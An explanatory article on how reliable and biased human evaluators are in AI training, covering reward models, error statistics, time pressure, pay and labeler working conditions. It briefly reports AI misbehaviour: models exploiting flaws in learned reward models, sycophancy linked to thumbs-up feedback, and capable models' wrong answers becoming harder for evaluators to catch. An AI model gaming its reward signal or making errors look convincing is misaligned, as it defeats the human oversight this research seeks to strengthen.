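# The reliability and biases of human evaluators in AI training

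## What do human evaluators do, and what counts as an error?

Human evaluators are people who judge the outputs of a language model, a program that writes text in response to a request. Researchers also call them raters, annotators or labelers. Some work for data companies that AI developers hire, some are specialists in the subject of the question, and some are ordinary users who press a thumbs-up button under an answer. Developers use their judgments to test models and to train them. In training, these judgments become part of the training signal, the information from which a model learns which outputs to produce more often. If many evaluators make the same mistake, the model can learn to produce the outputs they wrongly favor.

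Developers turned to human judgments because they could not specify what they wanted for some tasks, such as writing a tactful letter of condolence. Nathan Lambert's online textbook, the RLHF Book, traces reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the method of training a model to produce outputs that people will probably prefer, to such problems. Lambert writes in *Preference Data* that one intuition behind the method is that telling a good answer from a bad one is far easier than writing a good one. How far that holds depends on the material, and much of the research on evaluator error concerns cases where it fails.

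### Three ways of asking for a verdict

The most common task is pairwise comparison, in which the evaluator reads a request and two outputs and picks the better one. In many interfaces, the evaluator also rates how strong the preference is. A five-point scale runs from "A is much better" through a tie to "B is much better". Some early RLHF projects used an eight-point scale, which has no midpoint and so forces a choice. Lambert notes that developers usually reduce the answer to a binary signal before training, so a slight preference counts as much as a strong one.

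Evaluators can also grade a single answer, say from 1 to 5. They have to apply the same standard to every answer, and one person's 4 may be another's 3. Developers can turn grades into comparisons by pairing the highest-graded answer to a request with a lower-graded one.

A rubric is a written list of criteria that breaks the verdict into smaller ones. *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) sorts criteria into four categories and gives each criterion a weight. "Essential" criteria cover critical facts and safety checks, and an answer that misses one is invalid. "Important" criteria cover key reasoning, "optional" ones cover style or extra depth, and "pitfall" ones cover common mistakes. For a question about a drug, an essential criterion might be that the answer gives the correct maximum dose, and an optional one that it stays under a hundred words. A later section covers whether such lists make people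 more accurate.

The meaning of an evaluator's judgment depends on the task. A rubric or a grade can record that an answer is bad, but a comparison only ranks answers against each other. Lambert points out that the "chosen" answer is often not correct, only better than the others shown. If both answers are false, an evaluator who picks the less false one has made no mistake, but the label does not indicate whether either answer is true.

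### One comparison on its way into a model

Suppose someone asks what year the Suez Canal opened. Answer A is one line long and correctly gives 1869. Answer B is a well-written paragraph that gives 1859, the year digging began. The evaluator does not check the date, finds B more informative and picks it. The developer stores the request, both answers and the label "B".

The model that wrote these answers has already gone through earlier stages of training. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the company's usual order. It takes a model trained on large amounts of text, trains it further on example answers written by people or existing models, and then runs reinforcement learning, in which the model writes responses, receives scores for them and shifts toward the kind that scored well. People cannot score every response in that last stage, so the developer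 trains a reward model, a second model that takes a request and a response and returns a number, r, estimating how good people would find the response.

The numbers come from comparisons by way of the Bradley-Terry model. Sun, Shen and Ton trace its use back to the 1950s, when people began applying it to skill ratings and win predictions in board games and sports. Here outputs take the place of players:

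P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)))

Every output has a single score, and the chance that an evaluator prefers A to B depends only on how far A's score is above B's. If the scores are equal, the chance is 50%. A lead of one point makes it 73%, two points 88%, and three points 95%. Adding ten to every score does not change these chances, because the gaps stay the same. A score therefore has meaning only relative to other scores, and a high one is a prediction that evaluators will prefer that output to others.

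The developer trains the reward model by looking for scores that make the evaluators' choices probable under the formula. A standard penalty for each comparison is −ln P, where P is the probability the reward model gave to the evaluator's choice. If the reward model initially scored A one point above B, it gave B a 27% chance of being chosen, so the label "B" produces a penalty of 1.31, whereas "A" would have produced 0.31. Training then raises B's score and lowers A's. It also changes the scores of similar outputs, because the reward model has to score text that wasn't in its training data. Here the similarity may be in length and confident tone.

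After that, reinforcement learning continues without the evaluator. Lambert, in *Reward Modeling*, calls reward models proxy objectives, meaning that the language model trains toward their scores rather than toward the preferences themselves. Some systems use the reward model only to choose among candidate outputs. *Human-Guided Harm Recovery for Computer Use Agents* (2026), for instance, describes a reward model that is trained on human preferences between plans for repairing harm and then used to pick the highest-scoring plan. In both cases, the evaluator's mistake about the canal affects outputs that the evaluator never saw.

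### Quality, verdict and prediction

The example involves three things that are easy to confuse. Response A is better by the developer's standard, the evaluator chose B, and the reward model predicts what evaluators will choose, perhaps giving B a 60% chance. Training then pushes the model toward responses that the reward model predicts evaluators will prefer.

Training a larger reward model on more data can help it predict evaluators' judgments more accurately, but it doesn't bring those judgments closer to the actual quality of the responses. A reward model that predicted evaluators perfectly would reproduce every error they share, and a test that compares its predictions with new human labels would count those errors as correct.

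The formula also doesn't account for why people disagree. If three out of four evaluators choose A over B, the best-fitting gap is ln 3, or about 1.1 points, whether the fourth misread the question or simply prefers B.

"Error" has a stricter meaning for questions of fact than for questions of taste. The year a canal opened is a matter of fact, so researchers can give the question a gold label, the answer they treat as correct when they score evaluators, though a gold label can itself be wrong. In the lecture *On "Preferences" and Preference Data*, Lambert presents two short poems about an optimistic goldfish, written by two leading models of early 2025, and asks which is better. Preferring either poem is not an error, but an evaluator can still go wrong by skipping a stanza, by choosing differently the next day for no reason, or by having tastes unlike those of the people who will use the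 model.

Kraus and Kroll (2025) argue in *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* that part of the disagreement among evaluators is noise that careful methods can reduce. The rest, they argue, is information about what people want, and developers should keep and use it. They also argue that where users need to agree with a model's decisions, the training data should represent those users' preferences.

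Most real requests involve both fact and preference. A legal memo, for example, has to state the law correctly and read well, but evaluators often give only a single label for the better memo. If an evaluator picks memo B for its clarity, the reward model receives the same label as if the evaluator had picked it for its account of the law. Counts of evaluator error come mostly from questions of fact, where answers can be checked against a gold label.

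### Noise and bias

Evaluators' errors can be noise, which varies at random and averages out over many judgments, or bias, which leans in one direction and remains after averaging. Suppose each evaluator picks the better of two answers 75% of the time, with random errors. If they judge independently, a majority vote of three evaluators is right 84% of the time, and a majority vote of nine is right 95% of the time. Now suppose the worse answer is longer and better laid out, and only 40% of evaluators still pick the better one. Adding votes then makes the majority less accurate, and it is right 27% of the time with nine evaluators but only about 2% with 101.

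When only one person labels each pair, the reward model averages judgments across many similar pairs. Random errors mostly shrink the gaps between its scores. If evaluators share a preference for long answers, the reward model learns a bonus for length, which training can enlarge.

### False acceptance

Evaluators who approve or reject single answers can err by rejecting a right answer or accepting a wrong one. The false acceptance rate, which many papers call the false positive rate, is the share of wrong answers that they accept. For example, if 70 of 100 answers are right, an evaluator who accepts 90% of the right answers and 40% of the wrong ones will accept 63 right answers and 12 wrong ones.

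| | Right answers | Wrong answers | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted | 63 | 12 | 75 |
| Rejected | 7 | 18 | 25 |
| All | 70 | 30 | 100 |

The evaluator approves 75 answers, of which 12, or 16%, are wrong. The false acceptance rate is 40%, because the evaluator approved 12 of the 30 wrong answers. Readers need to check which of these figures a paper reports, because the share of wrong answers among the approved ones depends on the model as well as the evaluator. Suppose the same evaluator judges 100 answers to harder questions, and only 30 are right. If the evaluator still approves 90% of right answers and 40% of wrong ones, that makes 27 right answers and 28 wrong ones, so just over half of the approved answers are wrong.

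Overall accuracy hides much of this. In the table, the evaluator judges 81 of 100 answers correctly, but someone who accepted every answer without reading it would judge 70 correctly.

### Agreement

Gold labels are expensive, and for the hardest questions nobody has them. Researchers therefore often report agreement instead, which is how often two evaluators give the same verdict. Raw agreement makes evaluators who accept most answers look more reliable than they are. Suppose two evaluators each accept 80% of answers and give the same verdict on 80%. If each had accepted answers at random at that rate, without reading them, both would accept 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% and both would reject 0.2 × 0.2 = 4%, so they would still agree on 68%.

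Cohen's kappa, the usual correction, measures how much of the room above chance the two have filled:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement) = (0.80 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.375

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance, so 80% agreement is a modest result here.

Neither figure measures accuracy. Two evaluators who always choose the longer answer will agree every time, however many of their choices are wrong. Their kappa will be 1 as long as the longer answer is sometimes on the left and sometimes on the right. Low agreement doesn't always mean that someone made an error. If two people disagree on a yes-or-no question of fact, one of them is wrong, but two people who disagree about the goldfish poems may just have different tastes.

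### Where human judgments enter training now

Developers publish little about their human data, but Article 53(1)(d) of the EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to release a summary of the content they trained on (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, 2026). In its *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic includes preference data used in reinforcement learning and states that chats may go into training when users send feedback through the thumbs buttons. In the system card for the same model, Anthropic describes hiring crowd workers through data platforms for preference selection, safety evaluation and adversarial testing, which means trying to provoke bad behavior.

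Other developers give similar but shorter accounts. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* lists human-preference data among the material for the later stages of training, as does Google's EU summary for Gemini (2026). xAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card* (2026) mentions reinforcement learning on "human and synthetic reward signals". OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) covers data from vendors and experienced professionals, and interactions with products such as ChatGPT, but does not mention preference labels. OpenAI gave more detail in 2025. It named correctness, helpfulness, safety and whether users like the answers among the things its reward signals have to capture, and disclosed that an April 2025 update to GPT-4o had added thumbs-up and thumbs-down data as a signal.

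Lambert writes that the balance between human and AI preference data in the latest models is not public, and that as of 2026 no open model has come with fully open human preference data and the methods behind it. He says a smaller contract with a data vendor might cost about $500,000 and deliver weekly batches for six weeks, and that the buyer should expect to discard more of the early batches than of the later ones.

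AI training now uses automatic checks and LLM judges, which are language models that stand in for human evaluators, alongside human verdicts. A program can test whether a mathematical answer matches the reference answer or whether code passes its tests. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to this kind of training, recommends such checks wherever a task allows them, because they return the same score every time and cost almost nothing to run. A learned reward model is only an approximation, with flaws that the model being trained can exploit. Automatic checks mostly can't assess open-ended helpfulness, so the guide falls back on reward models trained on human preferences or labels for those tasks.

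LLM judges also depend on people. Some judges are generative reward models, which write a critique of two answers before naming the better one. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) write in *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* that the mainstream way to train these models is to reward them when their final choice matches the preference label. If a person supplied the label and got it wrong, the judge is rewarded for repeating the error. A judge can also match the label half the time by guessing between the two answers, whatever its critique contains. Wang and colleagues instead reward critiques that resemble ones written by people, and report better results on several benchmarks.

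People also set the standard when they write the rubric but leave the scoring to others. One test that xAI reports for Grok 4.6 scores code changes against criteria written by open-source maintainers. Another uses tasks from banking, consulting and corporate law, and counts a task as done only if the work meets every item on an expert's list.

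## How often do people miss errors as tasks get harder?

In studies where researchers already know which outputs are correct, people catch most errors in school mathematics but miss most flaws deliberately hidden in a short summary of a long passage. On graduate science questions, educated non-experts do little better than guessing. These results are hard to compare because researchers define difficulty differently and show people different shares of wrong outputs. Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to analyze yes-or-no decisions, helps researchers measure separately how well people can tell right outputs from wrong ones and how willing they are to accept an output.

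### Sensitivity and criterion

Signal detection theory assumes that each output gives the evaluator an impression of how right it looks, which can be placed on a numerical scale. Right outputs look better on average, but some wrong ones look better than some right ones. In the standard version, the impressions form two bell curves of equal width, one for wrong outputs and one for right ones. Sensitivity, or d', is the distance between the centers of the curves, measured in standard deviations. The criterion is the point on the scale above which the evaluator accepts an output.

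A neutral criterion lies halfway between the two centers. The share of correct verdicts is then Φ(d'/2), where Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x. A d' of 2 gives Φ(1), or 84% correct. A d' of 1 gives 69%, a d' of 0.5 gives 60%, and a d' of 0 gives 50%, the same as guessing.

Researchers can work out d' from two acceptance rates, using z, the inverse of Φ:

d' = z(share of right outputs accepted) − z(share of wrong outputs accepted)

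The evaluator in the previous section who accepted 90% of right answers and 40% of wrong ones has a d' of 1.28 + 0.25 = 1.53. With the same sensitivity and a neutral criterion, that evaluator would accept 78% of right answers and 22% of wrong ones. Much of the 40% false acceptance rate therefore comes from leniency. Telling this evaluator to be stricter would reduce the number of wrong answers accepted but increase the number of right answers rejected.

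### From school mathematics to graduate science

In *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces*, Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) had 125 participants each review ten solutions to grade-school word problems. The solutions had four to seven steps, and participants said whether each solution was right and, if not, pointed to the faulty step. There were nine kinds of error, such as a missing step or a wrong unit conversion. Participants who read the solutions as plain text took about 65 seconds per problem and had an error detection rate of 73.5%. In the pool, 450 of the 500 solutions were wrong, so the usual 50% chance level is a poor baseline. Someone who called every solution wrong would have given the right verdict on about 90% of them, though without finding the faulty steps.

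The arithmetic was easy, so some of the difficulty must have come from following the text. When the researchers drew the same reasoning as a diagram, detection rose to 85.6%. But a better display doesn't always make people more accurate. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), people who reviewed the steps of an AI agent, a system that carries out tasks on a computer, missed small errors with large consequences. With a redesigned display, they found errors faster and felt more confident, but their accuracy did not meaningfully improve.

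In *Justified or Just Convincing?*, Zhu, Truong and colleagues (2026) had 19 undergraduates who had passed a placement test judge model answers to harder mathematics problems, at about the level of American high-school competitions. Half of the 40 answers were wrong, so guessing would have given 50%. The students judged 83.6% correctly when they saw only the final answer, and 80.9% when they also saw the model's justification. Each figure comes from about 150 judgments, so the difference is only about four judgments and could easily be chance. If the students had no bias toward calling answers right or wrong, their d' was just under 2.

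Zhu and colleagues' students scored higher than the participants who checked grade-school problems, but the two results don't show how accuracy changes with difficulty. Zhu and colleagues selected students for mathematical skill and asked only whether the final answer was right, while Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues asked people to find a planted mistake in a chain of steps. Also, a harder problem doesn't necessarily contain errors that are harder to find.

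In an older experiment from *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (Saunders, Yeh and colleagues, 2022), labelers summarized some aspect of a long passage and deliberately included a hard-to-detect flaw in some of the summaries. Other labelers then listed every fault they could find. They had no time limit, and the instructions asked them to take long enough to cover all possible criticisms at least 90% of the time. They found the planted flaw in 27% of cases (±5 points), and in 45% when they were shown eight model-written criticisms.

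The labelers had to name the flaw rather than choose between two verdicts, so the task has no simple chance level. They missed 73% of the planted flaws, but this is not a false acceptance rate, because a labeler could miss the planted flaw and still mark the summary down for something else. The same experiment included summaries written by a model. Without help, labelers found fault with 54% of these summaries and rated them 5.6 out of 7 on average. With help, they found fault with 78% and the average rating fell to 4.9. The unassisted ratings were therefore probably higher partly because people had missed faults.

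The hardest questions in this group come from GPQA, a set of 448 four-option questions in biology, physics and chemistry that Rein and colleagues published in 2023. Specialists wrote the questions so that a web search would not be enough to answer them. *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026) reports that highly skilled people from outside the field got 34% right after spending over 30 minutes on average with unrestricted web access, while people who had or were working toward a doctorate in the field got 65%. The second group's score rose to 74% after leaving out questions where they later identified a flaw. Guessing would have given 25%.

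These people were answering questions, not judging a model's outputs, so their scores can only be used to estimate how well someone could judge answers by solving the problems independently. Suppose a non-expert works out an answer and accepts the model's answer only if the two match. They accept 34% of the model's right answers. If their own mistakes are spread evenly over the three wrong options, they also accept 22% of its wrong answers. If half of the model's answers are right, 56% of the non-expert's verdicts are correct, compared with 77% for a specialist using the same method. Reading the model's explanation could help a non-expert do better, or could persuade them to accept a wrong answer.

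Many recent tests use only GPQA Diamond, a subset of 198 questions. It includes only questions that both specialists answered correctly and most non-experts got wrong, so poor non-expert results on it are partly due to this selection.

*AI Hallucination from Students' Perspective* (2026) cites a study in which medical trainees were 55% accurate at detecting hallucinations, false statements that a model presents as fact. The same trainees were 44.2% accurate in complex clinical cases, which is worse than random guessing if half of the outputs contained a hallucination.

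People do not always allow for their own limits when judging answers. In *Evaluating Language Models for Mathematics through Interactions* (2023), participants first said how confident they were that they could solve a problem. Some who had little confidence later rated a wrong model answer as completely correct. The researchers reported instances of this but not a rate.

### Hard to do, easy to check

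Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues (2024), in *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable*, put five kinds of task on a common scale of difficulty. They asked people recruited online, mostly non-experts, how likely a person was to fail at each item, and used the replies to score each item from 0 to 100, the percentage of people expected to fail. In a second survey, participants marked model outputs as correct, incorrect or avoiding the question, or said they were unsure.

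The models, which ranged from GPT-3 to GPT-4, made more mistakes on harder items. Participants could recognize which items were hard, but they did not reject outputs more often to match. They rarely accepted wrong answers to easy additions, and they did well on a wider range of anagrams. On the other tasks, the researchers found very few difficulty levels, even low ones, at which participants accepted wrong answers rarely enough to be safe.

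Anagrams can be much harder to solve than to check. One item, with a difficulty score of 97, was to find an English word made from the letters "elmtweoascnednkg". Few people would find "acknowledgements" unaided, but anyone can check it by crossing off letters. Another item, which scored 92, was to name the city with the most people less than 27 km from Toronto. Checking an answer to that takes about as much work as finding one, because the evaluator has to know that no larger city lies within that distance. Code, which a later section covers, can be easy or hard to check, since running a program may expose a fault quickly or not at all.

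Errors may also become harder to recognize as models improve. Zhu and colleagues scored seven models on how well a judge could tell their right answers from their wrong ones after reading the model's justification. The most accurate models tended to score lowest, mainly because their wrong answers were harder to identify. The judges were LLMs, though, and showed moderate agreement with the student participants (kappa of about 0.5). A later section describes an experiment in which Wen and colleagues tested with people whether training on human feedback makes errors harder to catch.

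### When errors become rare

Better models also make fewer errors, and people may be more likely to miss errors when they are rare. The evidence comes from visual search, in which people look for a target such as a weapon in an X-ray of a bag. According to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*, Wolfe and colleagues found in 2005 that people missed 7% of targets when half of the displays contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. Psychologists call this the low-prevalence effect. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* cites work showing it in trained radiologists and airport screeners too.

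*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications and found a large shift in the criterion when targets were rare, but no reliable change in sensitivity. If the target is a flaw in an output, this shift means that evaluators accept outputs more readily. Smaller studies reported larger shifts, so the average may be somewhat inflated.

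An evaluator who only wants to get as many verdicts right as possible should shift this way. With nine right outputs for every wrong one, the best criterion is ln 9 / d' standard deviations below the halfway point, or 1.1 when d' is 2. The table shows this evaluator's false acceptance rates.

| Sensitivity (d') | Half of outputs wrong | One in ten outputs wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 16% | 54% |
| 1 | 31% | 96% |
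| 0.5 | 40% | over 99% |

An evaluator with a d' of 2 accepts about 8 wrong outputs per 100 reviewed when half are wrong, and about 5 when a tenth are wrong. So when errors are a fifth as common, the number accepted falls by only about a third. With a d' of 0.5 and a tenth of outputs wrong, the evaluator does best by accepting practically everything. Paying evaluators for overall accuracy would encourage this, even where a missed error does far more harm than a needless rejection.

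People may also miss errors because their attention lapses. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) had 60 people search for targets that appeared in either 10% or 50% of trials, and they attribute most misses of rare targets to such lapses. If they are right, asking people to be stricter would not be enough, since a person who isn't paying attention may never see the error. Long shifts and tight deadlines, which a later section examines, could make such lapses more common.

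The closest evidence from data labeling comes from an experiment, analyzed in *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (Epping, Caplin and colleagues, 2026), in which students sorted images of white blood cells into cancerous and non-cancerous. When 10% of the cells were cancerous, the students missed 51.1% of the cancerous ones. Majority votes of seven students missed even more, because individual students were wrong about cancerous cells more than half the time.

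Epping and colleagues then ran a field experiment with 290 users of a commercial labeling platform. The platform mixes images with known answers into the work and tells users whether they judged those correctly. A fifth of the unlabeled cells were cancerous. When the researchers raised the cancerous share among the known images from 20% to 50%, users missed fewer cancerous cells in the unlabeled set but gave more false alarms. At 20%, combined yes-or-no labels from nine users missed 28% of cancerous cells, and image classifiers trained on such labels missed 24%.

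Nobody appears to have run the equivalent test on AI outputs, with evaluators judging the same material while the share of wrong outputs varies, and the result is hard to predict. Caruso and colleagues found a larger effect when people learned after every trial whether they had been right. They also describe sorting tasks in which people without such feedback did the opposite and widened a category as its members became rare. Evaluators who get no feedback on their verdicts might likewise start to treat trivial faults as errors. But the students who sorted blood cells also got no feedback in the main part of their experiment. The researchers had told them how many cancerous cells to expect, and evaluators who know that a model is usually right may form a similar expectation.

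Ordinary users may also miss rare errors because they don't check for them. *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes* (2026) reports that some people check an output only when it looks suspicious, and suggests that how inclined people are to check may change as mistakes become fewer or more subtle. Participants in experiments, by contrast, know they are supposed to look for errors, and usually find many. The students in Zhu and colleagues' experiment saw as many wrong answers as right ones. If the low-prevalence effect applies to this task, the same students would miss a larger share of errors from a model that was wrong one time in twenty.

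## What do time limits, fatigue and pay do to judgments?

In experiments, people judge more accurately when they have more time, though the gains shrink and can stop. GPQA's non-experts spent over half an hour on each question, and the labelers who looked for flaws in summaries had no time limit, but paid evaluators often get a few minutes per task, and some lose pay if they take longer. Researchers know much less about the effects of fatigue and pay, and published accounts of working conditions don't measure how many labels are wrong.

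### Why a deadline costs accuracy

Psychologists often describe a decision as gathering evidence until it reaches a threshold. An evaluator reading a solution counts each step that checks out toward accepting it and each step that looks odd toward rejecting it. When one side's lead reaches the threshold, the evaluator stops and gives a verdict.

Suppose each piece of evidence points to the right verdict 60% of the time. Each piece by which one side leads then multiplies the odds that it is the right side by 0.6 / 0.4 = 1.5. For a threshold of k pieces:

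P(right verdict) = 1.5^k / (1 + 1.5^k)

A higher threshold takes a lot more reading because 40% of the pieces point the wrong way, so the lead grows by only 0.2 per piece on average.

| Lead required | Average pieces read | Right verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 8 | 77% |
| 6 | 25 | 92% |
| 9 | 43 | 97% |

Raising the threshold from three to six takes 17 more pieces and adds 15 points of accuracy, while raising it from six to nine takes about another 17 and adds only five or six points.

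These are averages, and some items take much longer. Under a tight deadline, an evaluator who waits for a lead of six will often run out of time and have to go with whichever side is ahead. Evaluators who know the limit can settle for a smaller lead from the start, or lower the lead they require as time runs out. Either way, they give faster verdicts and make more mistakes.

Extra time helps only if the evidence is informative. For an evaluator who doesn't know the subject, each piece of evidence may point the right way only half the time, and then more reading won't improve on a guess. If a wrong answer is argued so well that only 40% of the pieces point the right way, an evaluator who decides once one side leads by three pieces is right 23% of the time, and one who waits for a lead of six is right 8% of the time.

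### Experiments that varied the time

The clearest measurements of how time limits affect judgments come from images. In *Characterizing Photorealism and Artifacts in Diffusion Model-Generated Images* (2025), visitors to a public website judged whether pictures were photographs or AI-generated. After the first five pictures, the site displayed each one for a randomly chosen length of time. People identified 72% of the AI-generated images after one second, 77% after five, 80% after ten and 82% after twenty, and removing the limit improved accuracy very little further. For real photographs, accuracy stopped rising at about five seconds.

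The extra seconds mattered most for images with flaws that people don't notice at a glance. Viewers correctly identified one AI-generated image 27% of the time after one second and 70% after twenty. Across all flawed images, accuracy rose most for those showing objects that could not work as drawn, such as a tennis racket with slack strings. A false step in a long proof may also take time to notice, although a reader has to work through a proof and can't take it in all at once like a picture.

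The evidence for written material is coarser. *Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints* (2026) found that people with sufficient time judged relevance, trustworthiness and stance better than people without it. Among those with sufficient time, people who could use a language model throughout scored 34.0% on trustworthiness, compared with 44.3% for people without one. The researchers advise caution about this difference because it was modest and did not appear in the other two measures. The experiment tested only two amounts of time, so it can't show at what point more time would stop helping.

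Other experiments do not isolate the effect of time. *Not Too Short, Not Too Long* (2026) tested how the length of a model's answer affects people's ability to find errors in it, but longer answers also took longer to read, so the study could not separate the effects of length and reading time. In *Who Thinks First?* (2026), people who had to engage with a task before a chatbot became available later evaluated passages in 17.4 minutes on average, compared with 22.2 minutes for people with an ordinary chatbot. The first group also scored higher on accuracy per minute, but two groups with equal accuracy would differ by 28% on that measure because of the time difference alone.

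Time limits also affect what a human test of a model can establish. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) gave 75 trainers 45 seconds to judge each solution to a grade-school mathematics problem, without calculators or scratch paper, and told them they might not have time to read everything. Participants in Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues' study took about 65 seconds per problem on similar material and still missed more than a quarter of the errors. Kirchner and colleagues' trainers had difficulty judging solutions from a model trained only to get the right answer. The main experiment did not vary the time limit, so it is unclear how much of that difficulty would remain with five minutes per solution.

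### What evaluators read before they choose

Even without a strict limit, evaluators don't read everything. In *Tracing How Annotators Think*, de Langis, Walker and colleagues (2025) recorded how 300 people read before making pairwise comparisons. Their dataset, PreferRead, covers 1,000 pairs of responses, each judged by three people. The interface blurred all the text except the part under the mouse pointer, so the researchers could log the order in which people read and for how long. Participants received $3 for a tutorial and ten comparisons.

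The average participant paused on 55% of the words in the responses. They may have read some of the other words too, because the researchers counted a word only if the pointer stayed on it for at least 160 milliseconds, and people pass over words like "a" faster than that. People skipped few words at the start of a response and more toward the end, especially in the response they rejected. An error in the last paragraph is therefore less likely to affect the verdict than the same error in the first, and a late correction to a weak opening is also less likely to affect it.

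In 54% of trials, participants went back to a part they had already left. In 38% of cases they returned to the response they eventually chose, and in 25% to the one they rejected. de Langis and colleagues suggest that people may be confirming that their choice is good rather than checking that the other response is worse. Participants re-read more often when they agreed with each other, and went back and forth between the two responses more often when they disagreed.

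People who disagreed also read more slowly, at 338 milliseconds per word compared with 315 for those who agreed. Slow reading need not have made their judgments worse, because when two responses are close in quality, people need longer to weigh the mixed evidence and are also more likely to disagree. Longer times can also accompany better judgments without causing them. In *We are not able to identify AI-generated images* (2025), 165 users did little better than chance when they answered quickly and improved with longer viewing, but they chose their own pace, so the slower answers may have come from more careful people. Only experiments that assign the time, as the photorealism study did, can separate its effect from the difficulty of the item and the habits of the person.

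PreferRead has no gold labels, so it measures agreement rather than accuracy. The mouse interface also slowed some readers, who may read ordinary text differently.

### Fatigue

There is little direct evidence on whether evaluators get worse over a session. *Same Words, Different Judgments* (Broukhim, Weibel and Jolly, 2026) found that people's ratings stayed stable over 20 comparisons while they worked faster, and concluded that sessions of up to an hour are viable. But at the average pace, the text sessions lasted under half an hour and the audio sessions about 45 minutes. Stable ratings also don't show that people kept paying attention, since an evaluator who stopped reading halfway could still give the same average rating, and the only attention check came at the start.

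Working days can be much longer than that. One rater quoted in a survey described below works eight hours a day. Dewis and colleagues argue that lapses of attention cause most misses of rare targets. If so, long days could do the most harm when evaluators check good models, because those models rarely make errors.

Fatigue can also distort comparisons between models. In a pilot, Kirchner and colleagues showed ten trainers the outputs of successive training rounds in order over a month. Because of this order, a change in the trainers would look like a change in the model, and the researchers later suspected that learning or fatigue had affected the results. In the main experiment, they assigned solutions at random and capped each trainer's work at four hours.

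### What different pay schemes reward

Payment per task rewards evaluators who set a low threshold. If each piece of evidence takes five seconds to read and each verdict pays 30 cents, the hasty evaluator in the table above, who waits for a lead of three, earns about $26.50 an hour, while the careful one, who waits for a lead of six, earns $8.60.

An accuracy bonus may not remove the incentive to hurry. In an hour, the hasty evaluator gives about 68 right verdicts and 20 wrong ones, while the careful one gives 26 right and 2 wrong. If the buyer pays only for right verdicts, the hasty one still earns more than twice as much. The careful evaluator earns more only if the penalty for each wrong verdict is more than about 2.3 times the payment for a right one. Hourly pay removes the incentive to hurry but doesn't reward care, and buyers who pay by the hour often set time targets.

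One careful evaluator is right 92% of the time, while the majority vote of three hasty evaluators, who take about as long in total, is right 87% of the time. The 87% figure depends on the hasty evaluators' errors being independent, which is less likely if people in a hurry all rely on the same visible features.

To penalize wrong verdicts, the buyer has to know which ones are wrong. Some platforms, including the one in Epping and colleagues' field experiment, mix in items with known answers. Without known answers, a buyer can score evaluators against the majority, but this rewards them for predicting what others will choose. In the earlier example, where only 40% of evaluators pick the better answer over a longer one, someone who does the checking and reports the truth would match a majority of nine 27% of the time, compared with 73% for someone who picks the longer answer. When 75% of evaluators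 are right, honest reporting matches the majority 95% of the time. The scheme therefore works well on easy items but penalizes accurate evaluators on items where most evaluators are wrong. A later section covers payments designed to elicit honest reports without known answers.

### Working conditions

*Ghost Workers in the AI Machine* is a report by the advocacy group TechEquity and AWU-CWA, a union of Google workers and contractors. It draws on a survey of 160 data workers in the United States, and interviews with 15 of them, conducted between April and July 2025. The median wage was $15 an hour. Of the respondents, 69% had to meet an "average estimated time" for each task, and more than half of those felt it was often too short to do the task accurately. A third skipped tasks or passed them on every week for this reason. If people skip the longest tasks, those tasks go to workers who are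 willing to rush them.

Some interviewees described losing money for being thorough. One, who reviewed videos for the data company Telus, said a task might allow five minutes for a three-hour video, and a reviewer who took ten minutes would be paid for five. A former worker for the platform Outlier said some tasks expired after an hour and paid nothing if the worker hadn't finished. Of the respondents, 31% had also been suspended as a penalty. Workers can't easily respond by being more accurate, since only 14% said the standards they had to meet were completely clear.

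Many also judged material they felt unprepared for. Some 46% said they received tasks without adequate training at least several times a week, and 13% said this never happened. According to AWU-CWA and TechEquity, Google encouraged raters to skip specialized material they lacked the expertise to judge until late 2024, when it began encouraging them to rate the parts they understood.

Contractors working on Google's chatbot, then called Bard, made similar complaints in 2023. Popular Science's *Google’s AI contractors say they are underpaid, overworked, and ‘scared’* cites a Bloomberg investigation in which raters had as little as three minutes per response. OSNews quotes the same investigation's finding that people without specific expertise assessed answers about medication doses and state laws.

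None of these accounts measures how often the resulting labels are wrong. The 2025 survey circulated on social media and through worker networks, so people with complaints may have been more likely to answer it, and a worker can feel rushed and still judge correctly. Data companies are better placed to measure errors. One Telus worker said the company scores its raters each week on quality-control tasks. Comparing those scores with the time spent on each task would give a first estimate, though the same worker said that training covers only ordinary cases.

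### Evaluators who use AI or stop trying

An evaluator can also save time by handing the work to a language model. In *People Training OpenAI’s AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI*, an article for the news site 404 Media, Cox (2026) interviewed three contractors on OpenAI projects. Two said that contractors had lost their jobs for using AI. One of them said it happened "all the time", and another contractor shared what appeared to be their own termination letter. Mercor, which supplies some of the contractors, told Cox that it bans the practice and removes anyone it catches.

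Contractors who use AI to do their work are difficult to catch. An internal document tells reviewers not to use AI-detection software, because it is unreliable. Reviewers look instead for signs such as repetitive wording and very fast work. These signs are more useful for written critiques than for a choice between A and B, where speed may be the only clue.

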